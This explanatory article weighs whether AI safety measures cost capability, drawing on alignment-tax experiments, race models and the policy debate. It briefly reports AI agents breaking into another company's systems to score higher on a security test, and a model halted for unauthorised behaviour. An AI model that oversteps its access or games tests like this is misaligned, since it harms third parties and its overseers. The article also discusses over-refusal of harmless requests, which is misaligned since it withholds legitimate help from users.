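# Do safety and capability trade off in AI systems? What restrictions do to productivity and security

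## What does it mean for safety and capability to trade off?

Safety and capability trade off when a change that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm also makes it weaker, slower or harder to get. Developers of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply) face a possible trade-off whenever they train a model to refuse dangerous requests, put a filter in front of it or hold back its release. Each of these measures is a safeguard, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines as a measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Whether a safeguard involves a trade-off depends a good deal on what one counts as capability and safety, and people use both words loosely.

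### What a model can do, and what people get out of it

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model may be able to find a flaw in a program when nothing blocks it, yet refuse a customer who makes the same request. It is best to use "capability" only for what the model can do when nothing blocks it, and to discuss separately what a given user can get from it.

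In June 2026, safeguards kept professional testers from reaching a model's full ability without reducing that ability. The American company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a publicly available version of its model Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards added. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model is called fallback, and on one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent.

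People also use "capability" to mean the useful work a model produces, which can be higher or lower than its ability would suggest. Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, gives an example in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Human evaluators significantly preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but was harder to work with because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Useful work can also fall while ability stays the same, for instance when an employee waits an hour for permission to run something the model finished in a minute. So we can't infer from a high refusal rate that a model has become less able, or from a good benchmark score that people get more done.

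### Safe behaviour and protection against misuse

Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This definition covers two rather different problems.

Safety can mean how the model itself behaves. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied this in agents, AI systems that act through tools instead of only answering. He tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate. In one, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete files and free as much space as possible, and the agent should infer that it must keep the important ones. In another, a user reports a fire and asks for the most suitable crew, and refusing would be about the least safe response. In cases like these, safety looks a lot like competence. For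 example, an agent that checks a patient's records before changing a dose is both safer and better at the job.

The other problem is preventing misuse, where the model may work exactly as intended but the user wants to do harm. This is hard because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Finding a vulnerability in software takes the same skill whether the person asking plans to fix it or exploit it. How much harm a safeguard can prevent depends on uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from other available tools. Researchers estimate uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. If a library book contains the same answer, the uplift is close to zero, so a refusal inconveniences a student while doing almost nothing to stop a poisoner.

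The purpose of protection against misuse is security in the ordinary sense, meaning fewer break-ins, thefts and attacks. (The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines the security "of an AI system" more narrowly, as the system's own resistance to tampering and leaks.) A count of blocked requests doesn't measure security in the ordinary sense, because an attacker who is refused may go to another model, and a defender who is refused may leave a vulnerability unfixed.

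### The trade-off curve

Suppose a developer scores every available version of a system on safety and general ability. The trade-off curve, which economists call a Pareto frontier, consists of the versions that no other version beats on both scores. The remaining versions lie inside the curve, and nobody choosing on these two scores alone has a reason to pick them.

In *SafeRI*, for example, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to improve the safety of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reads images as well as text. The safety score is the average of five tests, and the general score is the average of three. Higher is better for both.

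| Version of the model | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 88.85 | 44.95 |
| Safety add-on, always on | 89.41 | 60.44 |
| Safety add-on, on when needed (SafeRI) | 88.88 | 67.64 |

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, does worse than the always-on add-on in both columns. A developer who had used it could switch to the add-on and gain 0.56 points of safety and 15.49 points of general ability, so their problem is a poor method rather than a trade-off. If we set aside the last row for now, choosing between the unmodified model and the always-on add-on does involve a trade-off, because the add-on raises safety by 2.85 points but lowers general ability by 7.41.

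The last row, left out until now, is SafeRI. It uses the same kind of add-on, a small set of extra parameters that steers the model towards a safe reply, but leaves it off by default. As the model writes, a detector reads its internal state at each token (a word or piece of a word). When the detector puts the probability of unsafe text above 0.8, the add-on switches on for the next eight tokens, or longer if the detector triggers again. The rest of the time, the original model runs unchanged. Including SafeRI moves the curve outwards, because gaining 2.32 points of safety now means losing only 0.21 points of ability. The always-on version is still on the curve, as the safest of the four, but choosing it over SafeRI gains only 0.53 points of safety and loses 7.20 points of ability, so one would want a very good reason to do so.

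A safety measure can also reduce capability without improving safety, and the result depends partly on its settings. When Ma and colleagues let the add-on run for 12 tokens instead of eight, the system scored marginally below the unmodified model on both measures. DTR and IMMUNE, two published defences they tested on the same model, also scored below the unmodified model on both.

The averages should be read with some caution. The gap between 88.85 and 88.88 seems too small to mean anything, and the "safety" average partly measures usefulness. One of its five tests, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, and a model loses points for refusing them. With the always-on add-on, the XSTest score fell from 90.50 to 81.33, while the score on HADES, a set of attacks that use harmful images, reached a perfect 100. Measuring only how well a model stops harmful requests would therefore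 give a different trade-off curve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, seems right to argue for reporting capability, robustness of behaviour and the developer's public disclosures separately instead of combining them into a single safety score.

A pattern in the results can also be mistaken for the curve. Plaut trained four models for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other and for both at once, and the outcomes fell close to a single downward line, with more safety meaning less help (R² = 0.77, so the line accounts for 77 percent of the variation). The line shows where this kind of training took these models, but the training missed better results that were possible. His training data included models that scored highly on both measures. They used a simple strategy of gathering information with their tools and then offering the user clear options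 without acting, which usually earns full marks for safety and high marks for helpfulness.

Some researchers deliberately look for such points. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that each step of safety training moves a model's parameters in some direction, and that part of this change may disturb parameters on which general skills depend. They estimate the sensitive directions from a small sample of general tasks and remove the part of each change that lies along them. The method is guaranteed to preserve general skills only approximately, for small steps and for the skills in the sample. Even so, in one comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 72.64 for resisting harmful requests, against 63.60 for ordinary preference training, with instruction-following about the same.

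### The alignment tax

The usual name for the price of safety is the alignment tax, or safety tax: the loss in general ability or usefulness caused by making a model safer. Sun and colleagues write it as a subtraction,

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training),

where Φ is the score on a fixed set of general tests. If the score goes up, the tax is negative. The forum LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry marks out the extremes. With no tax there is no reason to release the unsafe version, and with a maximal tax a safe system is useless, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none.

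Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax*, which AI safety researchers first used in conversation, to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. An early research paper to use the term and measure the effect was Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021). It tested whether models did worse on unrelated tests when fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant were added before their input. Small models often did worse, and large ones hardly or not at all. Three months later, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), explained that the tax matters in practice because developers might not adopt a technique with a high one.

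Leike's essay broadens the term to include the expense of doing the safety work and the time it adds before release, as well as lost performance. He also proposes measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the safer model needs to match the old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one to do that, the tax is 100 percent.

"Tax" is used in two senses here, which causes a lot of confusion. The subtraction above compares two models, so it shows no tax when a developer leaves the model unchanged and puts a filter in front of it, even if the filter blocks half of all customers. Leike, by contrast, counts the cautious restrictions on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as a performance tax because they made some legitimate uses harder. Both usages are defensible, but a system with no tax in the first sense can have a heavy one in the second.

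### Where the cost can arise, and who bears it

Safety can cost something in five places, and the bill goes to different people.

1. Training alters the model itself, so any loss of ability falls on all its users, including those who never ask for anything risky.
2. Filtering checks requests and answers with a separate program, and the people who lose by it are those whose legitimate work resembles something dangerous.
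3. Access rules reserve a less restricted model for vetted users, at the expense of anyone who fails the vetting or is still waiting for it.
4. Limits on agents confine what an AI system may touch or require a human to approve its actions, and the person supervising pays in time and unfinished tasks.
5. Delay of release makes every would-be user wait, while the developer forgoes the revenue.

Developers can have trouble telling whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter. A program that uses Fable 5 receives the same signal, "refusal", whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* directs developers to a second field to learn which filter blocked it. The distinction matters because the company can replace an overcautious filter without changing the model, but an overcautious model needs more training.

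The filter in such a system is usually a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and blocked. A false positive is a legitimate request that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it allows. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a retrained classifier that blocks far fewer harmless biology questions than the one at launch. Anthropic still has it block dual-use questions along with the clearly harmful ones. A vaccine researcher whose dual-use question is blocked would therefore consider the block a false positive, even though the classifier worked as intended. Better classifiers will not prevent such blocks, because they result from the rule that dual-use questions should be blocked.

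Fallback to a weaker model reduces the loss, since the researcher gets a weaker answer instead of none. For users of the later Claude Opus 5, the switch is automatic unless they turn it off. If they do, the conversation pauses and they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Fallback helps more when the two models are closer in ability on the task.

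All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anybody can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, and the developer can't filter that copy, check who is using it or recall it. The developer can control only how the model is trained, which a determined user can partly undo with further training, and whether to release it. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A filter on a closed model therefore withholds roughly the capabilities gained in those months from anyone willing to use an open-weight model instead.

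## Why is safety described as competing with capability?

Most safety work slows a developer down a little, and a lead of several months leaves little room for delay. Testing and monitoring take up chips and engineers that could otherwise be used to train the next model and make it more capable. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and announced that over 100 more technical employees would move to safety-related projects. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

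Few people dispute that safety work uses resources. People disagree about whether it leaves the developer with a worse product or a worse competitive position, and whether it makes everyone else safer.

### A race between two developers

The usual worry is that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

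A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. As μ increases, skill matters more and skimping on precautions matters less.

In an example with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither of two teams knows its own skill or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects a score of 0.5. If one cuts its precautions to s = 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5 percent and its expected score rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and they keep responding to each other until both reach s = 0.5. There, each expects 0.25, and moving to either 0.4 or 0.6 would lower that to about 0.24. Cutting precautions has halved both teams' expected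 scores and raised the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent.

In general, lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of finishing first by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the races the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of them when there are n teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, s is 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more, and these give the following chances of disaster.

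| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk is lower when teams are less hostile to each other and when the technology rewards skill more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, in every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by dropping its precautions, and when everyone knows the ranking, a leader with a narrow lead can't take many precautions without risking that lead.

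The subtraction c − s assumes that safety and capability trade off, so the model can't be used to test whether they do. If precautions made a team faster, no team in the model would skimp on them. The model does show how a modest slowdown from precautions can lead to a large risk once teams respond to one another.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a newer working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models the trade-off as a budget instead of a subtraction, with each firm dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal now has negative expected value, because a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway. Giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises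 or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical point. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* adds that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can come out better off.

### When developers spend cheaper safety on speed

Lowering the alignment tax, meaning whatever developers give up to make a system safer, could encourage them to adopt safer techniques, but they might still take as much risk as before.

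Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors reached this result in a 2022 working paper on what they call the safety-performance trade-off. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how it arises. Suppose a developer accepts a 10 percent risk of disaster to build a system of a certain power, and a new technique halves that risk. The developer can keep the system as it is, with a 5 percent risk, or build a more powerful one that brings the risk back to 10 percent. If its rivals choose more power, it may fall behind unless it does the same. Economists call this risk compensation, and the standard example is a driver who goes faster because of the seat belt. Seat belts still save lives overall, but competition between AI developers can cancel the whole benefit of a safety technique.

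*Racing to the Precipice* implies the opposite. If precautions lowered a team's score by half as much, the score would become c − s/2. This has the same effect as doubling μ, so in the two-team race the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero. The results differ because *Racing to the Precipice* assigns a working AI a value of 1 however powerful it is, so a team gains nothing by using the reduced penalty to build a more powerful one. Trager and his co-authors let the prize grow with performance, which seems closer to the actual market.

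Even in Modeling Cooperation's model, cheaper safety always helps once further performance is prohibitively expensive, because developers can't spend the savings on more of it. Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies are careless, since they are already building the most powerful systems they can. Moderately careful companies can still increase performance, so only a large safety improvement is sure to make them safer. Modeling Cooperation also notes that a safety improvement could in theory increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

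### Those who would pay the price

Some people agree that safety requires giving up some capability and think we should do so. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, defends this view in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls the policy capability restraint, which means slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. He argues that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, then someone who rules out slowing down is planning to die in those cases.

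A common answer is that nobody can risk slowing down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this in its headline to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if country A builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if country B does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If B is rushing, A should rush as well. If B holds back, whether A should rush depends on how much A would mind a world led by B.

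To put numbers on this, we can score survival under A's own lead as 1 for A and extinction as 0, and assume that a world where neither rushed is worth halfway between A's lead and B's. If A values B's lead at 0.5 and B holds back, holding back gives A 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, while rushing gives 0.5, so A should hold back too. If B's lead is worth nothing to A, holding back gives only 0.45 and A should rush, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. On these figures, A should rush when B holds back only if it values B's lead below about 0.11, which takes rather extreme enmity.

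Game theorists call the milder situation a stag hunt. Either cooperation or racing is stable once both sides expect it, so telling everyone that the other side will race can cause a race. Carlsmith admits that the real situation could be worse than either game, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless.

A single developer can also "burn a lead", in Carlsmith's phrase, by spending its head start on safety. This requires no one else's agreement, but it lasts only as long as the lead. Collective restraint could last longer, but he lists possible downsides: more concentrated power over AI, ground lost to authoritarian states, political backlash, and a buildup of unused progress that later reaches an unprepared society all at once.

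Amodei has moved towards restraint as the models have changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world and studying them would have taught little about controlling models that could. Current models offer plenty to study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not reach those levels first.

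The sequel, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models. The wait is meant to give people time to study the new model first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety work would be exempt, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and the law would cover only companies at the frontier.

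At most, a developer that waited alone for 90 days could lose its whole lead over American rivals and a quarter to a half of the six to 12 months by which American models lead Chinese ones. The real loss should be smaller, because the staff and the older models would keep working. The developer would lose only the extra speed that the new model could have added in those weeks, though this will matter more as models do more of the research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. That is roughly a fifth of what Amodei would make compulsory, and about what one would expect from a company that believes the race models.

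Others think the plan proposes too little. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent systems, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The strategy behind the plan is also disputed. Anthropic tries to stay in front so that it can pull other companies towards better safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to the front draws the others into racing too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

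### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, thinks incumbents would profit from the rules. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies making many small custom models cannot.

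He is right about fixed costs in general, since an audit takes a far larger share of a start-up's income than of Anthropic's. But a law confined to frontier companies wouldn't cover the small custom models he mentions. A waiting period also isn't a fixed cost, and it most burdens the company with the strongest new model, which at present is often Anthropic.

His charge is stronger when applied to what might happen later. A start-up that reaches the frontier would become subject to all the rules at once, and the experts who advise the agency might be close to the incumbents. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece about the September essay, raises both points. It also criticizes Amodei for leaving out product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so would cost a large company more. Amodei addresses this last criticism in the November essay, where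 he writes that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued.

Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) points out that both companies were calling for regulation while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company would ask for common rules if it wanted to keep competitors out, but also if it wanted to be careful and feared being overtaken. Looking at whom the rules bind and what they cost each firm is therefore more useful than asking about motives.

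### Safety as part of the product

Sacks also makes one of the better arguments on the other side. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a security test. Two months later, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, so it is "simply good business" to give up some raw power for reliability. He still describes trading capability for reliability, but the developer loses nothing by the trade if customers prefer the result.

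Unreliable models delay their makers' work. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own training. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers waiting for the model got no benefit from its capabilities. Safety work that prevented the behaviour would also have got the product out sooner.

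This argument is limited because markets reward the safety that buyers notice. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company will switch to another supplier. It has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a poison, since the harm would fall on someone else. So commercial pressure should do more to make models behave well than to prevent misuse, and it will do least to prevent disasters that would ruin customers and rivals alike.

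A related claim is that trust widens adoption. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. His account is decent evidence about recruitment, though he has a stake in it, and rather weak evidence about sales. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the delay and the waiting period. One morning's trading can't show much, but it hardly suggests that investors saw the delay as a disaster.

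### Is the choice a false one?

Several writers argue that it is a mistake to treat safety and capability as a choice. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Bengio and Privitera argued that we can have progress, safety and democratic participation together. They proposed that governments invest in beneficial uses of existing AI, fund research on making AI trustworthy, put oversight of AI under democratic control, and monitor who is using large numbers of AI chips.

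Most of these proposals would plausibly help with more than one goal. Start-ups, for instance, would gain if the large models they build on were already safe, because a three-person company can't fix those models' safety problems itself. But the monitoring proposal includes a possible licensing regime in which only certified developers could train the next generation of models, and Bengio and Privitera say some development might need to be slowed. A developer without a licence would still see a trade-off between safety and progress. Their argument is strongest as a claim that current policy is well inside the trade-off curve, so there is a lot to gain before anyone has to give anything up.

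In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez make a similar argument about openness. They reject the choice between releasing powerful open models without adequate oversight and leaving a few companies in charge. Instead, they propose publicly backed institutions that could study frontier models and share what they learn responsibly. Such institutions would ease the conflict if someone funded them, but they wouldn't remove the hardest case, which is deciding whether to release a dangerous model's parameters when there is no middle option between downloadable and not.

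### Do safety tests measure anything besides capability?

If safety and capability usually rise together, more capable models should usually score higher on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this across dozens of models. For language models trained to chat or follow instructions, the paper used principal component analysis to combine scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a general capability score. This score is the weighted combination along which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. The paper then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking by safety. A result of 100 percent means the two rankings are in the same order, −100 percent means they are in reverse order, and a higher safety score always means safer.

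| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when facts are missing | −37.3% |
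| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the top four safety tests tracked general capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests track each other. A developer could raise these safety scores by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The tests at the bottom measure what a model tends to do more than what it knows, and more capable models did worse on them.

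Small changes in how a safety property is measured can greatly change how strongly it correlates with capability. One example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent when measured by the Brier score, a common metric, but 20.1 percent when measured by root mean square calibration error. The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often, so it mixes calibration with accuracy.

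Both sides can cite these results. People who think the conflict is exaggerated can point out that several properties we want in a safe system, such as moral knowledge and freedom from common misconceptions, seem to improve with capability. People who think safety needs its own budget can answer that those properties would have improved anyway, and that flattery got worse.

The correlations in the table don't show how much capability a particular model would lose by being made safer. The models differ in size, data and budget, and a developer with more money can improve both safety and capability. Expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and higher top speeds, but that doesn't tell us whether heavier brakes would slow a particular car. Plaut trained the same models in different ways and found that the safer versions were less helpful. Safety and capability can therefore rise together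 across models even if making any one of them safer makes it less capable. The figures are also from 2024, when Llama-3 70B had one of the higher capability scores. Developers can change a correlation by training against a particular fault, so sycophancy, for example, needn't keep getting worse as models become more capable.

### Which claims can be checked?

*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas) recommends testing contested claims empirically where possible, to help hostile camps find common ground. Quite a few of the claims about safety and capability are specific enough to test.

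One claim is that a developer who delays a release falls behind. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months on safety grounds. One could test the claim by comparing Anthropic's test results, revenue and customers with those of its rivals before and after such delays. A single delay won't settle the question, and the comparison would understate the harm of waiting because developers are more likely to wait when they have a comfortable lead.

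To test the prediction that developers move faster when safety takes less work, researchers need to see developers' internal records. These could show whether a company that adopted a faster testing method ran more tests or released its model earlier. If the trade-off model is right, moderately careful developers should speed up the most, and those already at the limit of performance should hardly change.

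Researchers can test whether safety work is also capability work by starting from one model and using the same computing power with and without the safety training. They can test the claim about trust by comparing customers who were affected by an incident or a new safeguard with similar customers who weren't. To check the charge of regulatory capture, they can measure how many small firms a law covers, how much of their income those firms spend on compliance, and how many new small firms still enter the market.

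Some of the disagreement would remain even then. The extinction probabilities in Carlsmith's example are judgements about an event that nobody can repeat. How bad it would be for a rival to win depends partly on values, and in both his example and the two-team race, changing the number assigned to that outcome is enough to change whether a developer should slow down.

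## Does safety training make a model less able?

The alignment tax, a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, can be large. The reasoning model s1.1-32B, for example, averaged 63.40 percent on three tests of mathematics and science before one kind of safety training and 32.49 percent after it. The tax was

63.40 − 32.49 = 30.91 points,

or almost half the original score. Other methods have brought the loss close to zero, so most of the figure reflects how the training was done.

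### The "Safety Tax" experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They used three versions of the open model Qwen-32B-Instruct that other groups had already trained to reason. They then trained each one on 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable refusals, going through the set five times.

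They tried two kinds of refusal. In DirectRefusal, every answer consists of the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain answers, written by a larger DeepSeek model, contain long reasoning about the particular request before the refusal. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B. The last column is the share of 1,000 new harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, as judged by a separate moderation model.

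| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips and almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. Training with SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only 7.09 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful prompts.

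For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report only GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1.01 points, perhaps because a related model had written the examples, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO-32B's score fell 8.08 points with SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent, so it didn't trade capability for safety.

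The numbers are less reliable than they look. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there amounts to three problems. The harmful prompts also vary a lot in seriousness, and one of the paper's examples asks for the F-word in Spanish. When a later team that included Huang repeated the DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B, the model lost 18.2 points on the mathematics test MATH500, compared with 42.8 in the original.

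Neither set of training examples included a harmless question, so the models never practised thinking a request over and then helping. A developer who wanted to keep a model useful would be unlikely to train it this way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that safety training can badly damage a model's abilities than that it necessarily does so.

### Learning from another model's answers

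Both recipes use supervised fine-tuning, which makes each successive token of an example answer more probable. If another model wrote the example, it will contain many tokens that the model being trained would rarely have chosen. The model being trained then learns the other model's way of reasoning along with the refusal, and this can affect how it does mathematics.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on the smaller s1.1-7B. As they added more DirectRefusal examples, the model's solutions to mathematics problems became less like its original ones, and its accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent.

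The proposed remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. It rewrites the chain of thought and the final answer separately. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter rejects it and keeps the original text. The model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests before safety training, and the table shows the results of training with three sets of safety examples.

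| Safety examples | After training on the originals | After training on rewrites | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 13.7 |

Rewriting recovered 30.2 points on DirectRefusal but only 3.4 on STAR-1, whose examples reason from a safety policy. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence, and R1-ACT always follows the same three steps. Some of the damage may therefore come from training on a thousand examples that follow one formula, regardless of who wrote them. Rewriting changes both the authorship and the formula, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

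The tax disappeared when Xie and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained only a small add-on with the rewritten DirectRefusal examples. The average reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2, and the average share of safe answers on three tests rose from 38.3 to 98.7 percent. Training the same add-on with the original examples didn't make the model any safer.

A model can learn to refuse with very little training. Training on ten STAR-1 examples raised a model's share of safe answers to 98.2 percent, so it could presumably already recognise harmful requests. But it also learned to refuse far too much, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 100 percent to 30.2 percent.

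### Changing a whole answer to correct its opening

A model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's token probabilities on 500 harmful requests with and without an instruction to be safe. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, especially at openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and much less after the thirtieth.

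Supervised fine-tuning gives every token in an example equal weight. In a 500-token refusal, the ten tokens that matter most for safety make up 2 percent of what the model learns to copy. Training on the other 490 also changes the model's parameters, which does little for safety and risks weakening its other skills.

Fu and colleagues' alternative, OPSA, corrects the model while it writes its own answers:

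1. The model answers a training prompt in its own way.
2. A frozen copy of the model reads the same prompt with an added instruction, which tells it to refuse if the prompt is harmful and to help if it is harmless.
3. At each token of the answer, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

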